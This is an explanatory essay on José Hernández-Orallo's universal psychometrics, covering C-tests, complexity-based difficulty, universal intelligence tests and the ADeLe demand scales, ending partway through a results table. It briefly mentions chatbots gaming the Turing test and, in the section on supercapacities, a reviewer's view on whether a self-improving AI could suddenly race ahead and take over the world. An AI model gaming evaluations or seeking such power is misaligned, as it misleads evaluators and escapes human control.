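# José Hernández-Orallo's universal psychometrics and the measurement of minds beyond human level

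## The book, its programme and two ways to define difficulty

Universal psychometrics is a research programme that aims to measure the cognitive abilities of people, animals and machines within one framework. José Hernández-Orallo, the computer scientist who named it, is Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and a professor, on partial leave, at the Universitat Politècnica de València. His main statement of the programme is *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), a 568-page book that draws on psychology, the study of animal behaviour and the theory of computation.

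Most tests of ability are given to people less able than the tester or about as able. A teacher knows the answers to the exam, and a psychologist who builds an IQ test can count on a few people in the sample getting the hardest questions right. Neither holds when the test-taker is a machine that outperforms everyone who might examine it. This raises the question of whether a tester can grade a mind more able than their own. Hernández-Orallo asks something similar in the book's *Preface* (2017): "Do we need intelligence to evaluate intelligence universally?" The answer depends largely on where a test's scale of difficulty comes from and whether it extends beyond the ability of the people who made it.

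### Tasks and abilities

AI researchers have mostly tested their systems by picking a task, such as chess or translation, and checking whether the machine does it well. In his survey *AI Evaluation* (2016), Hernández-Orallo traces this habit to Marvin Minsky's definition of AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. But a machine can do a task well and be unable to do anything else, because its designers did the thinking beforehand. Hernández-Orallo says it was really the research team behind Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that beat Garry Kasparov.

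The extreme case is what he calls the "big switch", a program that identifies which of a known set of problems it has been given and runs the solution that somebody wrote for that problem. It can get full marks on the set, but it has no solution to run for a new problem.

Hernández-Orallo's alternative is ability-oriented evaluation. He defines a cognitive ability as a property of an individual that lets it perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. The ability is necessary for those tasks but need not be sufficient. Driving a car, for example, requires spatial ability and other things too. To measure an ability, a tester therefore samples from a wide class of tasks, preferably keeping them secret until the test. Hernández-Orallo also rewrites John McCarthy's rival definition of AI, the making of intelligent machines, without the word "intelligent". In his version, the aim is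 a machine that can cope with tasks that are new to it and that nobody has prepared it for.

The distinction between testing tasks and testing abilities is one of degree, because a class of tasks becomes more like an ability as it gets broader. A contest named after an ability doesn't necessarily test that ability. AI researchers hold a planning competition, for example, but the entrants can't tell when a new problem calls for planning, so the researchers decide that for them. In 2016 Hernández-Orallo thought ability-oriented evaluation had barely begun, partly because there were so few general systems to try it on. That reason no longer applies, since language models now take on tasks nobody built them for.

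### Why not an IQ test, or the Turing test?

An IQ test already looks like a test of ability, and in 2011 Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, proposed giving one to IBM's program Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In their reply, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University, pointed out that a program had passed IQ tests years earlier, and that it was a third-year undergraduate's project that took a quarter of a semester's work.

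The program, which Dowe and Pritika Sanghi described in 2003, had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It looked for patterns such as arithmetic progressions, squares and Fibonacci sequences. On question formats it could not handle, its score was what random guessing would give. Its scores on twelve tests ranged from 59 to 112.5 and averaged 96, compared with a human average of about 100. Dowe and Sanghi were clear that the program was not intelligent.

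IQ tests work for people because people who are good at completing number series tend to be good at much else, so a short test can stand in for a long one. That correlation need not hold in machines. The tests also assume a lot about the test-taker, starting with the ability to read the instructions. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that if Detterman had picked only questions that machines fail, he would have built an elaborate CAPTCHA (a distorted-letter puzzle that websites use to keep bots out), and he would have had to rebuild it every time machines improved.

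They think less of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. They call it a test of humanity. It gives no graded score, it needs human judges, and chatbots can game it. In 2014 the organisers of one event declared the test passed because a program called Eugene had convinced 33% of its 30 judges that it was human. A more basic problem for measuring minds beyond human level is that the best possible result is to seem human. In a 2017 blog post, *Warning intelligence not included*, Hernández-Orallo doubts that "human-level" machine intelligence is a clear notion, because people themselves now vary so much with the technology they use.

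### The machine kingdom

He proposes widening the set of subjects until humans are a special case. The "machine kingdom" comprises any interactive system, whether biological, artificial or a mix, and whether an individual or a group. It includes an ant colony and a person with a laptop. Calling all of these "machines" rests on the Church-Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a universal computer can carry out any effective procedure. *Mammals, machines and mind games*, in The Conversation, explains that on this view a test that could measure any machine would also measure any animal, including humans.

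Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) required that a scientific measure of intelligence not be designed to favour one kind of system. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) separate the task from the interface, so that a tester can give exactly the same task to subjects as different as a dolphin and a chatbot. The tester can adapt the interface to the subject, using pictures, sounds or rewards of fish, provided that the interface neither gives away part of the solution nor hides information about the task.

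They acknowledge that generality has a drawback, since measurement becomes harder and less efficient the less a tester knows about the subject. They do not want to replace IQ tests for people. But a test for an unknown subject must adapt, moving to harder items (single questions or task instances) when the subject succeeds and easier ones when it fails. To do this, the tester must know the difficulty of each item beforehand.

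### Difficulty from a population

Psychologists usually get difficulty from people. They give an item to a large sample, and if few people solve it, the item is hard. Item response theory (IRT) is the statistical version. It estimates the difficulty of all the items and the ability of all the subjects together, from one table of right and wrong answers. In a common form with three parameters, the probability that a subject of ability θ gets an item right is

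p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. The success rate from guessing is c, and a, the discrimination, sets how steeply the success rate rises with ability around b.

Hernández-Orallo's survey gives an example with a = 1.5, b = 3 and c = 0.1. For a subject at ability 0, the exponential is e^4.5, about 90, so the success rate is 0.1 + 0.9/91, or 0.11, hardly better than guessing. At ability 3 it is 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55, halfway between chance and certainty, and at ability 5 it is 0.96. A tester can learn a lot from this item about subjects near 3, but almost nothing about the difference between subjects at 8 and at 12, who will almost always get it right.

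If everyone in the sample fails an item, we can't tell from their answers whether it is slightly or far beyond their ability. The probability of one failure is (1 − c) / (1 + e^(a(θ − b))), which rises with b. Raising b therefore always improves the fit slightly, and the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Suppose the ablest person in the sample has ability 5, with a = 1.5 and no guessing. That person fails with probability 0.989 if b is 8, 0.9994 if b is 10, and almost exactly 1 if b is 100.

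A statistician can get a finite answer by assuming in advance how difficulties are distributed, but then the answer comes from the assumption. The best-fitting ability is likewise infinite for a subject who gets every item right, as a mind too capable for the test would.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo raise a further problem with machines, which is deciding whose failures should count. Researchers can sample the human population, but there is no average machine, the stock of machines changes quickly, and anyone can write a program that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones.

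### Difficulty from the item itself

Hernández-Orallo avoids this problem by computing difficulty from the item, before anyone takes the test. He uses algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the programs that produce it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string on a fixed reference machine. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of around a million bits.

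K has two drawbacks as a measure of difficulty. No algorithm can compute it in general, and it ignores running time, so a string counts as simple if a short program outputs it, even if that program runs for a century. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a variant, Kt, that includes running time. The Kt of a string is the smallest value, over all programs that output it, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs.

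The logarithm reflects how long it takes to find the program. Hernández-Orallo (2015) explains this in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* using Levin's universal search, which runs in phases. In phase i, the search tries every program of length L up to i bits and lets each run for 2^(i − L) steps, including the time to check its output, so shorter programs run for longer. The search stops at the first program that produces the target.

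Suppose the program that determines a sequence's Kt is 10 bits long and takes 16 steps. Then Kt = 10 + log₂ 16 = 14. In phase 13, the search runs 10-bit programs for only 8 steps, which is too few. In phase 14, it runs them for 16 steps and finds the program. Roughly, it has tried 2^10 programs for 2^4 steps each, or 2^14 = 16,384 steps in total. Adding one bit to the program or doubling its running time raises Kt to 15 and makes the search take about twice as long.

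The search is guaranteed to take fewer than 2^(k+1) steps, here 32,768, if no program is the beginning of another program. In that case the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs is at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), so phase i takes at most 2^i steps, and phases 1 to 14 together take fewer than 2^15.

Intrinsic difficulty is measured as the logarithm of the number of computational steps it takes to find a solution, so even an item that every living person fails has a difficulty value. The first working example in the book is the C-test of 1998, a set of letter series.

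Series are a simple case because each answer is either right or wrong. For tasks in general, Hernández-Orallo replaces "the program that outputs the string" with "a policy that scores well enough", so a task's difficulty depends on the score required. In his running example, which researchers have given to many animals, including a dolphin called Talon, the agent looks at two panels and picks the one with fewer dots. The dots vary in size. An agent can attempt this without counting by sampling random points on each panel, checking how many land on black, and choosing the panel with fewer hits. This agent is right 87% of the time with 100 points per panel, 75% with 10 points, and 57.5% with a single point. The higher the required score, the more computation an acceptable policy needs at minimum.

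One lucky trial does not show that a policy is good, so Hernández-Orallo adds a third term, the logarithm of the number of trials needed to judge it. Many animal studies use 80% success as the threshold. By his formula, it takes about 97 trials to establish with 95% confidence that the 100-point agent meets this threshold. The 50-point agent, which is right 85% of the time, does half the work per trial but needs about 200 trials, so the total work is about the same.

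Hernández-Orallo names several weaknesses in the approach. The difficulty of a single item only makes sense relative to a wider task. As a division problem, 1252/626 seems harder than 6/3, but if either were the whole test, the best policy would be to answer "2" without dividing. The choice of reference machine also matters. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. This constant matters little for long strings, but for a short item with a difficulty of 14, a constant of ten bits would be a large change.

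Still, the definition gives the tester an advantage that population data cannot, because the tester can write an item by starting with the rule. A tester who writes a 10-bit program and runs it for 16 steps knows, after almost no work, the right answer and that the difficulty is at most 14. It takes much more computation to show that no program with a lower combined measure of length and running time produces the same output. The general way to do that is to search through all such programs and find that none does. Hernández-Orallo agrees that finding the best policy is the hardest part of estimating difficulty. But the tester can do this computation slowly, ahead of time, even if the subject will later have to answer quickly.

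### Supercapacities and the price of each gain

In *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo asks whether scales can range from minimal cognition to "supercapacities", abilities well beyond the human. His definitions of difficulty set no upper limit. In chapter 11, a task is unsolvable only if its difficulty is infinite, which means that no policy with finite resources solves it. Every other task has a finite difficulty, however far it is beyond human ability.

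Subjects, by contrast, have a limit on the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. The 2015 paper argues for this when difficulty is K. If an agent whose own program is h bits long solves a task, then a program of h bits solves it, so the task's K is at most h. The agent's success rate is therefore zero on tasks with K above h. The argument does not carry over to Kt in general, though Hernández-Orallo thinks a similar bound holds where time affects the score and the agent's speed is finite. A superhuman mind would then have a definite place on the scale, if someone could produce items certified to be that difficult.

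The book's late chapters deal more with the consequences of such minds. In *Rooting for Ratiocentrism* (2017), chapter 17, Hernández-Orallo tries out a stance that takes intelligence, instead of humanity, as the reference point. From there he discusses superintelligence and its risks, the right to cognitive enhancement, and whether the right to vote should depend on how a being behaves. He writes more sceptically here than elsewhere and does not claim to show that these scenarios are likely, but he argues that if they came about, measuring cognitive abilities would matter far more than it does today.

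On this scale, each extra point of difficulty doubles the computation needed by a subject that solves items only by universal search. An item of difficulty 24 needs about a thousand times as much computation as one of difficulty 14, and an item of difficulty 34 about a million times as much. Peter McCluskey, in his Bayesian Investor review of *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), takes the book to show that at least one part of intelligence needs exponentially growing resources for linear gains on an objective measure. He believes the same holds, in general, for IQ.

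McCluskey was interested in the book because of the "foom" debate about whether a self-improving AI would suddenly race ahead of everyone. The book made him more confident that this is plausible only with a large hardware overhang, meaning spare computing power that better software could use immediately. It also persuaded him that such an overhang is more likely than he had thought. He warns that linear gains in IQ don't imply anything simple about gains in the power to take over the world.

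His reading seems right as far as it goes, but part of the result follows from the choice of units. The scale is a logarithm of search effort, so a steady climb on it is by definition an exponential climb in effort. Whether real minds need that much effort depends on whether they search blindly, and mostly they don't. A person who has seen many letter series tries the likely rules first. Hernández-Orallo notes that in interactive tasks, a learner that uses earlier trials can do better than plain enumeration. The exponential growth therefore describes one very general method and doesn't show how much effort a better-informed mind can save.

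### Reception

The Association of American Publishers gave the book its 2018 PROSE Award for computing and information sciences. Cambridge University Press's page for the book carries warm endorsements, but these count for less than independent reviews because the publisher chose them. One is from Dowe, Hernández-Orallo's frequent co-author. Detterman's is more interesting, because Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had told him in print that his IQ challenge would not work. He calls the book a "necessary first step" in uniting research on human and artificial intelligence.

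The same page has extracts from two reviews, also chosen by the publisher. Stephen Cave, in the *Financial Times*, described the book as an important step towards a less human-centred understanding of intelligence. Robert Greene, in the psychology review journal *PsycCRITIQUES*, called its range of scholarship extraordinary and recommended it to anyone interested in psychometrics, comparative psychology or AI.

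McCluskey is the more useful critic because his review is mixed. He thought the best parts approached the quality of Judea Pearl's *Causality*, but that the book achieved a smaller share of its author's ambitions than Pearl's did and sometimes lost focus. For nearly 200 pages he wondered whether it would get to anything important. The C-test then impressed him because it has objective answers and units, but he found Hernández-Orallo conceding that it measures something too narrow to call intelligence. He was also unconvinced by the book's case against using compression to measure intelligence, since people don't really try to compress things without loss. He concluded that the book is essential reading "for a rather narrow set of people".

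One of those readers was François Chollet, whose paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced the ARC puzzles that AI laboratories have since used as a benchmark. Chollet contrasts Minsky's definition of AI with Hernández-Orallo's rewriting of McCarthy's, and builds his own account on the second. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and considers skill at any one task poor evidence of it. He did not adopt the universal part of the programme. He argues that a test of general intelligence has to specify the range of tasks it covers, and that the sensible range is the human one.

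## The C-test and the first universal test, 1998 to 2015

Hernández-Orallo and a co-author, N. Minaya-Collado, presented the C-test in 1998. It was the first working test to take its difficulties from algorithmic information theory. The C stands for comprehension. Each item is a series of letters, and the test-taker has to give the next one. Hernández-Orallo prints three samples in his survey of AI evaluation:

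- difficulty 9: a, d, g, j, … (answer: m)
- difficulty 12: a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … (answer: g)
- difficulty 14: c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, … (answer: d)

The series of difficulty 12 alternates between two simpler series. The first, third, fifth and seventh letters are a, z, y, x, which step backwards through the alphabet, wrapping round from a to z. The letters in between, a, c, e, step forwards by two. The next letter continues this second series, so it is g. A program for the whole series must track two positions in the alphabet and alternate between them, while a program for "a, d, g, j" needs to track only one.

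### How the test makes its items

A small universal machine, rather than a psychologist, generates these series by running programs that print letters, and the test-maker throws out the ambiguous ones. For example, "a, b" could continue with "c" if the rule is to go through the alphabet, or with "a" if the rule is to alternate. The two rules are about equally long, so the item has no right answer.

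Strictly speaking, every series has this problem, because endlessly many rules fit any finite list of letters. The next letter after "a, d, g, j" could be a, if the rule is to repeat those four letters for ever. But a program for that rule has to store all four letters, which makes it longer than a program that moves forward three letters each time. Legg and Hutter (2007) report in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that the C-test keeps a series only if one rule that fits it is significantly simpler than the alternatives. Such an item is called "unquestionable", meaning that no rule of similar complexity continues the series differently.

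The difficulty of an item is a variant of Kt, so it counts both the length of the rule and its running time. The tester draws the same number of series, N, at random from each level of difficulty. In Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, the score of a subject π is

I(π) = Σₕ hᵉ · (number of correct answers at level h) / N

where h runs from 1 to the hardest level. The exponent e sets how much more the hard items count. Suppose there are eight levels, and someone solves everything up to level 4, half of level 5 and nothing after that. With e = 0 all levels count equally and the score is 4.5 out of 8. With e = 1 it is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 2.5 = 12.5 out of 36.

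### How people did

When people took the test, their success rate fell as the difficulty rose, and their scores correlated with their scores on an IQ test. This is encouraging because nobody had used human answers to set the difficulties. But Hernández-Orallo calls the results preliminary, and neither the 2014 note nor its published version, *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015), gives the number of people or the size of the correlation.

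He also writes that success was very small "from difficulty 8 on". This 8 can't be on the same scale as the sample items, because "a, d, g, j" has a difficulty of 9 and most people would find it easy. He probably numbers the levels in two ways. The axis on his graph of the human results runs from 7 to 14, which makes eight levels, while in the text he refers to difficulties from 1 to 8. If level 1 is 7 on the axis, then level 8 is 14, the difficulty of the hardest sample item.

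On that reading, the hardest items on the 1998 test were at about the limit of what its human test-takers could solve. The scale continues upwards, but the test had no items hard enough to measure a subject much better than them.

### A program that could pass

The first setback came from the small program that had scored about average on IQ tests. In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) acknowledged how little it did. It recognised question types from keywords, such as "number" together with "sequence", and a small change in wording could make it fail. They list nine common question types, but the program had working routines for only two: continuing a series and completing words with a shared prefix or suffix. They also had to retype most of the questions into a format it could read.

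Sanghi and Dowe didn't give the program a C-test, but Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) inferred in *Comparing humans and AI agents* that simple programs could do well on C-tests too. This seems right, since it is not hard for a programmer who has seen a few items to write routines for steps through the alphabet and for interleaved series. Universal search is also a short program, and it would solve C-test items up to whatever difficulty the available computation allowed.

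Hernández-Orallo accepts that this "sharply dashed" the work, at least as a way to test general intelligence in machines. He still thinks the C-test helps explain IQ tests and could be used to re-engineer them. His remedy was to extend testing beyond letter series to other abilities and to tasks in which the subject acts and receives rewards.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter worked out the interactive version first. They thought well of the C-test, which was, as far as they knew, the only formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. But they objected that its subject only looks at a series and predicts, whereas success in the real world requires being more than "an insightful spectator" and choosing actions that affect what happens next.

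In their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they argue that a definition should not be tied to particular senses, environments, goals or hardware. Their own definition scores an agent π on every computable environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment. An environment with a K of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a K of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, arguing that an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations, so the test should mostly reward agents for doing that.

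The measure covers agents ranging from very simple adaptive ones to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score. Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because K is incomputable and there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a large sample of environments and perhaps replacing K with Kt, as in the C-test.

Hernández-Orallo objected that in many environments all agents score the same or get stuck after a few steps, and that the formula ignores the agent's speed. His most damaging objection is about the reference machine. If an environment has a K of 5 bits on one machine and 15 on another, its weight drops from 1/32 on the first to 1/32,768 on the second. The environments with the smallest K carry most of the weight, and a change of machine affects them most. In the 2014 note, he concludes that one can get virtually any measure of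 performance out of the formula by choosing the machine.

The C-test is less exposed. It uses complexity to sort items into levels, then samples evenly within each level, so no item loses half its weight for each extra bit. He also says that the conditions on the series reduce the dependence on the machine. They can't remove it, because the items are short and a different machine could still change their order. (His 2026 successor to the C-test uses a language model as the reference machine.)

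### The anytime test and its trial

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed a universal test meant to deal with these problems. It was to cover the whole machine kingdom without a human examiner, starting with very simple environments and adapting to the subject's performance and speed. It is called an "anytime" test because the tester can stop it at any time, and the score becomes more reliable the longer it runs.

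For the environments, Hernández-Orallo designed a class of small worlds made of connected cells. Two agents called Good and Evil move through them, leaving positive and negative rewards in the cells they visit. The design is useful because a subject that moves at random has an expected reward of zero, and no subject can get trapped where its actions stop making a difference.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested a simplified version on people and on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error how much reward each action tends to bring in each situation. The people were 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. Each went through seven environments of three to nine cells, taking 350 steps in total. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, and had to work out which symbol was Good. Q-learning received the same 20 sets of environments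 in its own format.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward per step (range −1 to 1) | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation of reward with complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference between the means was not significant (P = 0.506). The published test statistic implies an upper limit of about 0.05 on the human lead, at 95% confidence, so the small sample was not the only reason for this result.

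The complexity measure worked to some extent. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated the complexity of each environment by compressing the pattern of moves that Good and Evil followed, and both people and Q-learning earned less when the pattern was more complex. The test therefore made sense for each kind of subject separately, but it scored people and Q-learning at the same level. In his master's thesis on the project, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) had required that differences in score match the real differences expected between the systems, and the test did not meet this criterion of success.

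The set-up partly explains the result. The experimenters had chosen Q-learning's two settings by trying 400 combinations on random environments of this kind, for 1,000 sessions each, while the people had no such preparation. This version of the test did not adapt to the subject, and Good and Evil repeated a fixed cycle of moves whatever the subject did. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the main problem might be the choice of environments. A universal distribution mostly produces very simple patterns, and even its complex environments do not allow rich interaction. People therefore had little chance to build on what they had learned or to deal with others, both of which they are good at.

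The trial also shows how much validating such a test depends on already knowing how the test-takers should rank. The experimenters could tell that something was wrong because nobody thinks Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. Someone comparing two minds beyond human level would have no agreed ranking to check the scores against.

### Difficulty as the length of a policy

By 2014 Hernández-Orallo thought that the move from series to environments had gone wrong at an earlier point. He disagreed with those who took Legg and Hutter's measure to be the generalisation of the C-test, because that measure is based on the complexity of the environment. In a letter series, the shortest program that prints the letters is both the task and the solution, so measuring either gives the same complexity. In an environment, the task can be much more complex than the solution. A video game with thousands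 of rules needs a very long program, but it is easy if holding down one button always wins.

He therefore defines the difficulty of a task μ as the length of the shortest policy that does well enough:

difficulty(μ) = min { L(π) : E[R(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε }

L(π) is the length of the policy in bits and E[R] is its expected score, between 0 and 1. The tolerance ε sets the minimum acceptable score, so with ε = 0.1 the policy must average at least 0.9. The button-holding game now has a very low difficulty.

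He also gives a variant in which a task counts as slightly easier if it has several adequate policies. A task has a difficulty of 20 if its only adequate policy is 20 bits long, and 19.5 if it has two of that length.

Tasks in which the subject's behaviour makes no difference are now easy to exclude. Their difficulty is about 1 if every policy does well and infinite if every policy fails, so a tester can avoid them by sampling between these extremes. The tester can also decide how much each level of difficulty should count. Legg and Hutter's weights favour simple environments, while Hernández-Orallo thinks hard tasks should count at least as much as easy ones.

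The reference machine still has some influence. Infinitely many environments can share the same shortest adequate policy, so the tester can't sample them evenly as the C-test does. Hernández-Orallo therefore brings back the weights 2^(−K(μ)), but only among tasks of the same difficulty. Changing the machine then affects which tasks represent a level, and it can also shift the difficulties themselves, because policy length depends on the machine too.

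### The cost of finding the shortest program

Finding these shortest programs takes a lot of computation. Legg and Joel Veness, who built a practical test based on universal intelligence, pointed out that working out the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test had taken more than 2 trillion program runs. They avoided the problem by picking programs at random and running them as environments. They acknowledged that, as a result, they didn't know the complexity of each environment, only the length of one program that computes it.

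Hernández-Orallo answered that they were talking about the complexity of environments, whereas his notion of difficulty depends on policies. He granted that difficulties may be hard to calculate, but argued that this is how real measurement works. Psychologists put most of their effort into preparing good items, and discard any whose difficulty is in doubt. He argued that it is better to do a lot of computation beforehand than to put every subject through thousands of useless tasks.

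This answer works well for human subjects but less well for subjects far beyond the tester. Two trillion runs for 15 symbols means that each added symbol multiplies the work by about 6.6. At a billion runs per second, 15 symbols take about half an hour. If the growth continues at that rate, 20 symbols take most of a year and 25 take about 10,000 years. Without that search, the tester may miss an easy solution to an item that looks very hard.

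### A ceiling for every subject

When difficulty is defined as policy length, the scale has no upper limit. One of Hernández-Orallo's example tasks is to output a long fixed text. If the text is random, each extra bit makes the task about one bit harder.

Each subject still has a ceiling, for the same reason as when difficulty is K. If an 80-bit policy does well enough on a task, the task's difficulty is at most 80, so the policy must fail on any harder task. A subject's characteristic curve, which plots its success rate against difficulty, must therefore fall to zero and stay there. The area under the curve is finite, so a tester can use it as an overall score without giving less weight to the harder levels.

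The guarantee fails once running time counts towards difficulty, as it does in the C-test. A 50-bit policy that runs for 2^100 steps can solve a task of difficulty 50 + 100 = 150, and with more steps it can solve harder ones. Hernández-Orallo notes that limiting the number of steps restores the guarantee. If the test allows at most 2^40 steps, the 50-bit policy can't succeed above difficulty 50 + 40 = 90.

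For large subjects, the ceiling is too high to be useful. A language model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, is about 16 trillion bits long, so the proof only shows that it will fail on tasks of difficulty above roughly 16 trillion. Hernández-Orallo suggested that a test could stop at 200, because searching through 200-bit policies without prior knowledge is very hard. But most of a model's length is prior knowledge. A model that has memorised a million random bits can succeed at a task of difficulty about a million by reciting them, yet it may fail to spot a new 30-bit rule. The ceiling is also far too high for people. A human genome alone holds about six billion bits, but the people who took the C-test failed almost every item at a difficulty of about 14.

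## Scales anchored to human performance

A search through programs can set the difficulty of a letter series, but nobody knows how to run such a search for a question about contract law or organic chemistry. For questions like these, Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues have based difficulty on test-takers' results or on human judgement. They started by applying item response theory (IRT), a method psychologists use, to machines.

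### Item response theory for machines

*Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, a 2016 paper by Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, tested 128 classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. Each case was an item and each classifier a test-taker. One dataset held the records of 270 heart patients, and another held 200 artificial points, with random noise added to a tenth of them. The researchers fitted the three-parameter IRT model to the right and wrong answers, and so estimated each case's difficulty, discrimination and guessing rate, and each classifier's ability.

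A case's difficulty mostly followed the share of classifiers that got it wrong, which is easy to count without any model. Discrimination was more informative. If only 10% of the classifiers get a case right and they are the best ones, the case is hard and separates strong classifiers from weak ones, but if they are a random mix, success on it means little. Discrimination can even be negative, meaning that better classifiers do worse. A wrong label can cause this, because a classifier that has learned the real pattern will be marked wrong. *Item response theory in AI* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues, 2019) continued this item-by-item analysis of classifiers.

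The ability scale in item response theory (IRT) shifts with the set of systems tested. IRT predicts success from the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 2 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Statisticians must therefore choose a zero, usually the average ability of the test-takers. A classifier one unit above the average of its set gets an ability of 1. Tested in a newer set that is two units better on average, the same classifier gets −1. In the tutorial *Item Response Theory for NLP* (2024), Hernández-Orallo and his co-presenters call this circularity a critical problem for AI. They add that IRT can't predict success on a new item, because the item has no difficulty value until several systems have tried it.

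The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is the main current use of item response theory on leading AI systems. It treats each benchmark as a single item and combines models' scores across benchmarks into one scale.

The ADeLe Team, which includes Hernández-Orallo, criticises Epoch's index in *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* because the scale depends on a collection of models and benchmarks that changes every few months, and because it reduces a model to one number. Epoch could hold the scores of a few reference models constant to stop the whole scale from shifting, but the distances between other models could still change as it adds or drops benchmarks.

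Researchers use factor analysis and similar methods to look for a few underlying abilities behind many test scores. In language models, they have variously found one, two and three. The ADeLe Team blames this disagreement on the choice of models and tests. If every model in a set has an ability, or none does, that ability explains no differences between their scores, so these methods can't find it.

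### How ADeLe works

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) is meant to provide scales that don't depend on which other systems take the test. People define the abilities in advance and describe what an item at each level requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues presented it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, with Hernández-Orallo as the corresponding author. *Nature* published the paper in 2026.

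There are 18 of these descriptions, or rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are volume, which is how long an item takes a competent person, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared online or in textbooks. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5+", with three example items per level. In the knowledge rubrics, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study.

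An item gets a separate demand level for each ability. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the subject has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the item may be at level 4 for modelling minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

OpenAI's language model GPT-4o assigns the levels. It reads one rubric and one item, reasons step by step and gives a number from 0 to 5. Zhou and colleagues used it to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 levels. They left out benchmarks on which models about as capable as GPT-4 already scored 75% or more.

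Five of the authors checked a sample of 900 annotations, 50 for each rubric. Three of them rated each item independently, and then they met to settle the larger disagreements. On the agreement index they used, 1 is perfect and 0.7 is the usual threshold for good agreement. The human raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.83 before the meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. GPT-4o therefore applies the rubrics much as these authors do, but the check doesn't show whether outsiders would too. Zhou and colleagues say that the levels have no ground truth and that good predictions would be a further reason to trust them.

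To measure a model, Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues run it on all the items and plot a characteristic curve for each ability, which shows the model's success rate at each level of demand for that ability. Most items demand several abilities at once, so each curve uses only items whose other demands are no higher than the demand for the ability being measured. The model's ability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the curve for natural science uses 3,785 items and crosses 50% at level 4.3.

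The model gets 62% of those items right, but this figure depends on the mix of item levels. If someone repeated the level 5 items 500 times, the percentage would fall below 40%, while the model's ability would stay at 4.3. The 18 abilities together form a profile that can explain a failure. If a model has ability 2 where an item demands 4, that is probably why it failed, even if its other abilities are high.

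The selection of items doesn't fully separate the abilities. An item that demands level 5 logic and level 4 knowledge of law counts towards the logic curve, so a model that is good at logic but lacks legal knowledge loses marks for logic.

The preprint profiles 15 models, all released by early 2025: six OpenAI models up to o1, five Llama models and four small models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models that write out their reasoning did better at quantitative and logical tasks and, more surprisingly, at modelling minds, although only about 300 items tested that ability. Profiles now exist for 21 models, none of them Anthropic's Claude models. For each group of abilities, at least one model scores above 5.

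The rubrics also show what a benchmark demands. By the ADeLe Team's criteria, nine of the 14 benchmarks it analysed measured none of the abilities they were said to measure.

### Predicting success on new items

ADeLe improves on ordinary IRT by assigning an item's demand levels before any system has tried it. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical model, to predict whether a given language model would get an item right. The random forest's inputs were the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

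They compared it with two baselines that work from the text of the question. One was a random forest using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and the other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task. The measure below is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher chance than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing scores 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

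| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
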